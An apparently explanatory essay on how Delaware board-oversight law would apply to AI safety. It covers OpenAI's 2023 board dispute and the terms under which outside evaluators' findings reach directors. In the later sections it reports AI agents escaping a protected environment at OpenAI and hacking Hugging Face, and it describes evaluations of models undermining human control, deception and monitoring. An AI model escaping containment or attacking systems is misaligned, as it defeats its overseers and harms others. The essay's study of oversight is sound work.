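Once a board has a reporting system, directors are usually not liable if information fails to reach them through it. In a 2007 case that the Supreme Court cited in its Blue Bell decision, managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of share options from the audit committee. The shareholders argued that a properly working committee must have known, but they lost. Claims also failed against the directors of a bank that paid $50 million over breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, and against the directors of General Motors, whose customers had been injured and killed. In the General Motors case, the judge thought the shareholders were only complaining that the board's reporting system should have been better.

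Boeing's new system faced the same test after a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and never put the bolts back. They did not record the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

This time the records showed that directors had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and that the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers. Zurn decided that many concerned ordinary business risks, such as inexperienced workers, or were unrelated to the missing bolts. To count as a red flag, a warning must closely resemble the disaster that follows and make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith.

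Boeing's directors received annual compliance reports stating that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action. Since 2019, the FAA had brought up Boeing's parts-removal policy several times, according to a later agreement between Boeing and prosecutors. But the shareholders could not show that directors knew what the letters and notices were about, so Zurn did not count them as red flags about missing removal records.

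If the reports had described each letter, the shareholders would have had a stronger case but might still have lost. Directors had received much fuller information about employees wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete than they had about the letters. According to the 2023 compliance report, efforts to stop the false certifications had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn still treated the problem as a risk that management was working on, not as a sign that the board had to step in.

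This could tempt directors to prefer vague summaries. But if a stricter rule meant that every warning in a board paper could make directors liable, their lawyers would tell them to ask for fewer papers. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Zurn was concerned that the shareholders' argument would turn thorough reporting from good practice into evidence of disloyalty.

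The bad-faith test is very hard to meet, even when the reporting was poor. Zurn said that gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, is not enough. The Blue Bell case was the first oversight case to go through a full trial, which ended only in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", although their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

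### The cost of an empty record

Few directors lose these cases, but the prospect of being sued can still influence them. A claim that survives a motion to dismiss exposes directors to years of litigation and questioning under oath. It also creates a reason to settle, as Boeing's directors did before any court had decided whether they acted in bad faith.

Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain company records, and the shareholders in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases used it before suing. In the first Boeing case, Vice Chancellor Zurn was willing to assume that any evidence in the directors' favour would have appeared in the records Boeing handed over (quoted in Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, 2021). So if the minutes don't mention safety, the court may conclude that the directors never discussed it. This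 gives directors good reason to put safety on the agenda and have the minutes record it.

Directors have less reason to check that what they hear is complete. A board could satisfy its lawyers with a safety committee, a quarterly report and minutes that record diligent discussion, even if managers had removed the worst findings from every report.

Shareholders also need evidence that management knew more than the board. At Blue Bell, some of it came from government inspection reports, which the shareholder could obtain without the company's help. An AI evaluator's report may be confidential and may never have been given to the board. A 2025 amendment to section 220 made such evidence harder to get by limiting most shareholder requests to formal records, such as minutes and papers given to directors. Those records usually don't include executives' emails about a finding.

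### Is AI safety a central risk?

No Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. Lawyers at Akerman argue in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that the existing cases provide a blueprint, so boards should ask whether their arrangements would pass the test in those cases.

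The comparison with Blue Bell is easiest to make for a company that mainly sells access to AI models. A dangerous fault in its best model could threaten the whole business, as listeria threatened Blue Bell's ice-cream business. A board with no regular way of hearing about safety tests would resemble Blue Bell's board. For a large company that sells many other things, such as Google's parent Alphabet, AI safety might be one important risk among several.

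Blue Bell and Boeing both operated under detailed safety rules. Delaware judges distinguish the risk of breaking the law, which directors must take seriously, from business risk, which they may accept if they think the reward is worth it. In the 2026 Boeing decision, Zurn quoted an earlier judge's view that "business risks are shades of gray" while legal risks are "black and white". Judges have left open the possibility that directors could be liable for ignoring a business risk, but only in an extreme case.

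Many AI dangers, particularly those involving misuse, could fall on the business side of this line. According to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026), an account of a recent case about a failed investment, directors' oversight duties cover compliance inside the company, not the detection of wrongdoing by outsiders. If someone used the model in the invented case to attack a water plant, the directors could argue that the attacker, not the company, broke the law. They could also accept a known chance of misuse as a business decision, unless some law required stronger safeguards.

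New AI statutes may supply such requirements, and some campaigners argue that older laws already do. In November 2026, four organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked another organisation's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. The suit is against the companies, not their directors, and its allegations are unproven. But if a court agreed that such failures are unlawful, an evaluator's warning about them would be much closer to a red flag that directors cannot ignore.

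Shareholders have begun to accuse directors as well. A lawsuit filed in federal court in California alleges that Alphabet's board ignored warnings about AI, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. The suit concerns the unlicensed use of creative works, images and voiceprints, where the alleged breach of law is easier to identify than in most safety findings.

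Tian (2026) argued in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door to shareholder lawsuits* that if Nvidia's directors never asked Huang, their chief executive, "that is the Caremark problem". The Blue Bell decision supports this argument if directors have no other way to learn about a central risk. It gives much less support for a claim against a board that receives regular safety reports but never asks to see the evaluator's original report.

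## What OpenAI's 2023 directors say they were told about safety

Few of the directors in the earlier cases asked to see an original document, but one at OpenAI reportedly did after Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the board that a safety panel had approved three new features of an AI model. According to press accounts, the director found that the panel had approved only one.

Former directors and executives have made several claims about what Altman did or did not tell them before the board dismissed him in November 2023. Altman denies misleading people. Some claims come from interviews and press reports, and others from sworn testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought in 2024.

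### The board and the safety panel

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, including the for-profit company that built and sold its models. The directors were supposed to put the nonprofit's mission, that advanced AI should benefit humanity, ahead of investors' returns. By that autumn the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora.

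On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed.

Several of the claims concern the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that reviewed models before release. The panel was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, whose members needed someone to tell them what it had decided. Toner has said that Altman was the directors' main source of information about the company.

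The panel's approval was also only a rough guide to safety. Toner testified that nobody has a clear-cut way to test whether a model is safe, and that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's running notes on the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

### Toner's claim about formal safety processes

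Toner made the broadest claim in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) called the interview her fullest account to date of Altman's dismissal. She said that on multiple occasions Altman gave the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. As a result, she said, directors could not know how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

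She was not under oath, and she did not identify the statements or produce documents. She said there were examples she could not share. She added that Altman had an "innocuous sounding" explanation for any single incident, and that the four directors stopped believing him only after years of such incidents.

Toner also accused Altman of sometimes lying outright to the board, but she described his information about the safety processes only as "inaccurate." That word leaves open whether he knew the information was wrong, since he could have been repeating a colleague's mistake.

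In a later sworn deposition, recorded and played to the jury in May 2026, she said that a pattern of behaviour rather than any one act had led to the dismissal, and that the pattern included problems with "honesty and candor". Robertson and colleagues report nothing further from her about which safety processes Altman had misdescribed.

### Three features of GPT-4

The most specific example comes from Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an extract from the book, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that the joint panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, by the commentator thezvi, gives the same figures but also takes them from Hagey, so the two summaries rely on a single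 source.

Altman reportedly gave this assurance at a meeting in December 2022, and Toner then asked for the documentation. One of the unapproved features reportedly let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own tasks, and another made it a personal assistant. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so a director had good reason to care whether the panel had reviewed it.

This claim comes from reporting rather than testimony, but it would be easy to check, because the paperwork Toner asked for should show which features the panel had approved by the date of the meeting. The paperwork would not show why Altman got it wrong, if he did. Someone may have misinformed him, or he may have treated an approval he expected as one he already had. The reason made little immediate difference to the directors, who would have believed that the panel had approved two features it had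 not.

### The test in India

Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors, even though he briefed them for hours at the December 2022 meeting. McCauley reportedly found out as she was leaving that meeting, when an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India.

Accounts differ on who was responsible. thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to start the test, while other reports say only that Microsoft went ahead. If Microsoft acted alone, it was mainly responsible for the missed review, and Altman may not have known about it by the time of the meeting. If he did know, he should have told the directors, because the panel was not working as they supposed if one of its two members could bypass it.

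*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news report from the trial, calls the Indian deployment one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. It also describes McCauley's testimony that Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. Piedmont Exedra reported another part of her recorded deposition, in which she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She said the board's concerns included resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff. Her sworn testimony supports the general complaint, but neither report quotes her on what Altman said or left out about India.

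### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said on the podcast that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She repeated this under oath, adding that it had not surprised her because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company.

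Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, supported Toner's account in court. She testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern that the launch happened without any communication with directors, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside OpenAI. Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But her testimony on this point matches that of Toner, who has no such ties.

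The best defence of not telling the board about ChatGPT's launch in advance is that hardly anyone expected it to matter. OpenAI reportedly described ChatGPT internally as a "low-key research preview", and outside developers had been using the underlying model since March. A chief executive does not need to tell the board about every small release. But Altman has since said that he expected ChatGPT to do well from the start and forced colleagues to release it when they thought it was not ready. If so, the directors missed a staff disagreement about whether ChatGPT was ready, as well as the launch date.

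Toner's complaint about ChatGPT is that Altman said nothing to the board. This supports her claim that the board was badly informed, but not her claim that it received inaccurate information about safety.

### What Altman told Murati

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. In a deposition shown at the trial on 6 May 2026, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

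She said she knew this because she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, after speaking to Altman, and found that the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model.

Altman made this statement to Murati, not to the board, so it is evidence of how he described a safety requirement to an executive who had to apply it. If she had believed him and repeated it, she might have told directors in good faith that the lawyers had cleared the model. But there is no evidence that this happened, and she checked his statement and stopped the error before it could affect the release.

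The written evidence reached the directors through Sutskever. Around October 2023, the three outside directors asked him for screenshots supporting what he had been telling them about Altman. He produced a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". One section covered Kwon's opinion about the Deployment Safety Board, and all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. In one message, Kwon reportedly told her he was "confused where sam got that impression". That supports Murati's account that Kwon disagreed with Altman, but the word "impression" also suggests Kwon thought Altman might have misunderstood something. An OpenAI representative later reportedly called the matter "not a big deal".

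Sutskever was much less certain about the incident when Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the panel. When he wrote the memo, he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but he had since realised he did not. He had "fully believed" Murati. He said second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but is "an invitation for further investigation".

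At the trial, Musk's lawyers went beyond the evidence when they asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati, the best available witness, had testified the day before that she sent the model to the panel. If her testimony and the lawyers' question concerned the same model, as seems likely, she contradicted the assumption that it was released without a safety review.

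### Altman's testimony and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", according to DW. He said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. The Daily Journal reports that he also acknowledged telling an occasional lie and having heard people call him deceptive. Neither these reports nor Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* includes an answer from him about the three features, India or the legal exemption.

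| Claim | Who made it, and was it sworn? | Documents | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner, on a podcast; she and McCauley gave sworn evidence about candour in general | None produced with the claim | OpenAI: the dismissal was not about product safety |
| Panel approved one GPT-4 feature, not three | Hagey's reporting; not sworn | Paperwork that Toner reportedly requested | Altman's general denial |
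| No word to the board about the test in India | Hagey's reporting; McCauley gave sworn evidence that Altman was not forthcoming | None cited in these accounts | Altman's general denial |
| No notice of the ChatGPT launch | Toner and Zilis, both sworn | None needed to show that directors heard nothing, but minutes might help | OpenAI's statement did not dispute it |
| False claim of a legal exemption, made to Murati | Murati, sworn | Screenshots in Sutskever's memo | OpenAI: "not a big deal" |

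The court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI did not rule on whether Altman had given the board inaccurate information. Musk had accused them of abandoning the company's charitable purpose. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the finding and dismissed his claims (AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). Even a ruling on the charity's money and purpose might not have settled whether what Altman told the board was accurate.

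### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's main answer relies on a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The company announced in December 2023 that two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had chosen the firm and would oversee its review (OpenAI (2023)). Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board.

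In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the old directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

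WilmerHale also criticised the directors for removing Altman in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience. But Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

After Toner's podcast, Taylor relied on the same findings, repeating in a statement quoted by PYMNTS that the decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return and that he was disappointed Toner kept revisiting the subject. When Toner and McCauley accused Altman in *The Economist* of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", Taylor and Summers responded there, again citing the review, according to The Decoder.

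Murati's testimony supports part of this reply. She described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and said her main concern was him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". She wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a better explanation of why they had dismissed him. She thought they had not followed a process people could trust, and that this had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

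Murati now runs a competitor to OpenAI, which might give her a reason to speak badly of Altman. But in 2023 she sided with him against the board on the question that mattered most to him, which makes her evidence about the legal exemption more credible.

### Does it answer the claim?

Taylor's statement and Toner's claim could both be right, since Taylor's is about why the directors dismissed Altman and Toner's is about whether what Altman told them was correct. A director might think that every OpenAI product was safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who gave a wrong account of how the company checked them.

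Toner had said much the same as WilmerHale before it finished its review. In December 2023 she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not AI safety (Fortune (2023)). Her podcast interview did not contradict this, because she gave the inaccurate information about safety processes as one of several reasons for the lack of trust. The others included ChatGPT and Altman's failure to tell directors that he owned OpenAI's investment fund.

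OpenAI's summary contains no finding on the three features, the test in India or any other particular statement. A defender of Altman could reply that if he had given false assurances about safety several times, WilmerHale would surely have treated them as a safety concern. This argument has some force, because the lawyers looked at the issues that people had raised with the old board. They probably heard about at least some of these incidents, and they still thought that the board could have kept him. But they could reach that conclusion without deciding that what he said was accurate.

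Toner's supporters can also read too much into the summary. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public announcement "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. This means the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but they could have been mistaken.

OpenAI could answer Toner directly by listing what Altman told the board about the Deployment Safety Board's decisions, comparing it with the panel's own records and marking any differences. The list would need one line for each of the three features.

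WilmerHale may have done something like this, but few people would know. People involved in the review reportedly said the firm wrote no report and briefed only Taylor and Summers, orally. Taylor said the briefings made a formal written report unnecessary. Altman reportedly believed that the directors who joined later had received the briefings too, but a person with direct knowledge denied that they had. WilmerHale's conclusions came from outsiders and concerned the chief executive rather than a dangerous product. Any director who heard only an oral or published summary could not compare it with the evidence. Zilis complained in court that the public never learned what had really happened. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, but said he had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

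### How the directors found out

The main claims concern OpenAI's internal processes, not reports by outside evaluators. The disputed information was what a panel had approved, whether a partner had skipped a review and what the lawyers had said. The closest thing to an outside safety finding came from an early tester of GPT-4, who reportedly noticed that the board did not know how easily people could get round the model's safeguards and had not tried the model before its early release. These gaps may reflect the directors' lack of curiosity as much as what management told them.

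The episode is still relevant to outside findings, because they would have had to reach the directors through the same people. Correctly reporting that a panel has approved a feature should be easier than summarising an evaluator's doubts about a test. If the board was told that three features had been approved when only one had, it had little reason to trust a summary of anything more complicated.

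Toner asked for records rather than rely on an oral assurance, which management could give whether or not it was true. Management could withhold records but not easily forge them. If the reports are right, a director who checked just one of the three features, picked at random, would have had a two-in-three chance of finding a problem.

The directors were less likely to learn of the India test by asking, because none of them had heard of it. McCauley learned of it only because an employee decided to tell her. If the two had not happened to meet, the board might not have known for months. Murati and Sutskever told the directors more, but they also chose what to pass on and when. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", so his concerns were of little use to the other directors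 during that time.

Staff can also be wrong or partisan. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Murati. Much of the information that reached the board by this second route therefore came from one executive, although the memo's length and many screenshots could make it look like evidence from many people. Sutskever also repeated her stories about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs without checking them, because it "didn't occur" to him. The memo suggested other people for the directors to speak to, but he did not know whether they had done so.

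Sutskever heard one piece of the evidence directly, but it concerned the board's membership. Hagey reported that in autumn 2023 Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written. According to thezvi, McCauley had said no such thing. The directors could discover this by talking to one another, without management's help. According to Futurism, Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he had problems with what he saw as some directors' conflicts of interest, and that they were unhappy with how he had tried to remove them from the board. He did not say that he had misquoted anyone. Sutskever had at one point supported Toner's removal, and thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish.

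Secrecy protected the directors' sources but badly weakened the directors' case. Sutskever sent his memo only to the three outside directors. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear", and he used a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. Altman therefore had no chance to correct any mistakes in the memo. After the dismissal, the directors said very little about their reasons, partly to protect Murati, according to thezvi. They did not explain themselves even to her when they made her interim chief executive. Most of the staff sided with Altman, whom they knew, over a board that would not give examples.

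The known discrepancies are the ones directors happened to catch, so they don't show how often Altman's statements to the board were wrong. He may have given hundreds of accurate answers that nobody had reason to mention. An inaccurate answer that no director checked would also be missing from anybody's testimony.

OpenAI has since made it somewhat easier for warnings to reach directors without the chief executive's help. When it announced the result of the WilmerHale review, it also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Its board now has a safety committee, which does not include Altman, that can request delays to model releases (Fortune, 2025), but only if it learns of a problem before the release.

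## Who receives outside evaluators' findings at AI companies

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has an agreement under which OpenAI's safety committee will receive its complete findings. The lab's pilot at OpenAI is due to begin in December 2026. Most of the other terms that AI companies and evaluators have published cover what outsiders may read, but don't specify whether the company's directors will get the full report, a summary by management or nothing.

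### OpenAI's earlier contracts

Before the current pilots, outside evaluators tested OpenAI's models under confidentiality agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reprints parts of these contracts. Evaluators had to keep OpenAI's confidential information "in strict confidence", and this information included their own work and the terms of the contract. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offered to pay its evaluators, though some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

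The reprinted clauses do not provide a way for evaluators to report findings to directors. They probably do not forbid it either, since a director of OpenAI is not an outsider to the company. But an evaluator who suspected that managers were withholding a finding would have had to work out alone whether the contract allowed writing to the board. A cautious lawyer would probably have advised sending everything to the usual contact.

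METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, worked under similar terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) warned at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. There is no sign that they weakened the findings, but neither a director nor any other reader could tell from the post alone.

In an earlier review, OpenAI asked outside experts to check how it had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A list like this would have helped directors in the invented case, because it would have included the advice to delay the release and management's reason for ignoring it.

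A company can also limit findings in advance by restricting what evaluators may study. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI limited the scope to 7–13 July, although related events had begun in May and continued after 13 July. The agreement covered the agents' behavior but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

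Directors would have needed answers to those excluded questions to decide whether it was safe for the company to carry on. Even if they had read everything the investigators wrote, they still might not have known whether the fixes would work. OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. The investigators did not see that report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A director who knew only that outsiders had contributed to the report could easily have thought they had confirmed all of it.

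The narrow scope had some advantages. METR and Redwood took no payment, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and published within seven weeks of the incident. A broader inquiry would have taken longer. Directors who wanted both speed and breadth could have commissioned a second inquiry into the excluded questions, provided they knew what those were.

### The four embedded assessors

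In September 2026, Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company instead of testing a finished model from their own offices. The four agreements differ in who the findings are for.

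Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is writing mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. It will also publish some of what it learns. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared this arrangement to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sending findings straight to the researchers who can act on them is quick, but it also lets those researchers decide what anyone above them hears.

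METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed scope. The two organisations have tentatively agreed to a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Apollo Research has the most detailed publication terms. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

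Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had skipped a safety test, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report without other evidence only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong, as Ilya Sutskever admitted he might have been about the GPT-4 Turbo incident. But it gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that may be about OpenAI's own managers. A director who noticed that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement could ask Apollo what the statement was.

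Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from its public report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

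Neither limit applies to directors. The Safety and Security Committee will receive "the complete, unredacted version" of Transluce's findings. The committee's members may be the only people outside OpenAI's management and staff who read results about internal-only models. Disputes over access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that doesn't resolve a dispute, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

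This would have prevented most of the losses in the invented case. Managers could still have shortened the finding, but the committee would also have had the original report. However, Transluce does not say who will deliver the findings or how soon. If management delivers them, it could wait until after a release or attach a reassuring note. The pilot is due to end around mid-January 2027, so nobody yet knows how the arrangement works in practice.

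OpenAI also controls much of what goes into the report. It can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment from OpenAI except computing, equipment and workspace. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to quietly influence the assessment.

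The other three assessors may have the same route to the committee, since OpenAI's announcement includes a common section on oversight and dispute resolution. The terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo concern public reports and leave open whether directors will receive the passages OpenAI removes.

Several researchers thought the four agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that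 assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The restriction on conversations matters because directors have learned of problems through conversations before, as Tasha McCauley reportedly did with the test in India. An employee who wanted to tell Apollo something similar would now have to accept OpenAI knowing about the conversation.

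### OpenAI's safety committee

The committee that will receive Transluce's findings belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI Group, a separate company with its own board, runs the business. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, he became a director of the Foundation but not of OpenAI Group.

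A memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general that month addresses this gap by letting Kolter attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information that board receives about AI safety. Under the terms of the restructuring, the committee can require safety measures, up to stopping a model's release. This gives it more power than the audit committee that most companies rely on to oversee risk.

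But Kolter's right to information is mainly a right to see what the company's directors see. If the invented finding reached them as one row in a risk table, Kolter would get the same row. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for managing severe risks, helps more because it lets the committee require reports and information from the company's leaders. A member would still have to know, or guess, that a report exists in order to request it.

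Under Transluce's agreement, the committee knows a report is coming rather than having to guess. In the economists' models, directors who know this should treat the report's absence as bad news. If the findings hadn't arrived by February, the committee could ask both Transluce and management where they were.

The directors of OpenAI Group have less direct access to Transluce's report, because Transluce's published terms don't provide for sending it to them. Kolter could tell them about it as an observer, and several people sat on both boards when the restructuring took effect. The directors would still get only a summary, but it would come from someone who has the original and does not work for management.

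### Anthropic's terms

In a 2025 pilot, before it was embedded at Anthropic, METR reviewed one of the company's own reports on the risks of its models. METR says Anthropic provided non-public evidence in the form of existing internal documents (some of them unredacted), written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. This list does not show how a serious finding by METR would reach Anthropic's directors.

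Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

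Anthropic says the arrangement lets it be "publicly accountable" when it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Evaluators see the secret material and tell the public what they conclude. Directors can also read these published conclusions without asking management for them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also included a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who disagreed with METR's interpretation would have little evidence with which to challenge it.

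Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help rival developers move faster. When Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked about them, Anthropic declined to supply the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

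Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for refusing a parliamentary committee, which might publish or leak what it received, but a poor one for refusing Anthropic's own directors, who already see trade secrets and owe the company a duty of loyalty. White's letter does not mention the directors. Anthropic could say whether they have received the full text without revealing its contents.

The directors would have had good reason to read another METR document published the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A board paper could accurately report that METR agreed the risk was low but leave out the finding about the threshold, which might be the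 one that called for a decision.

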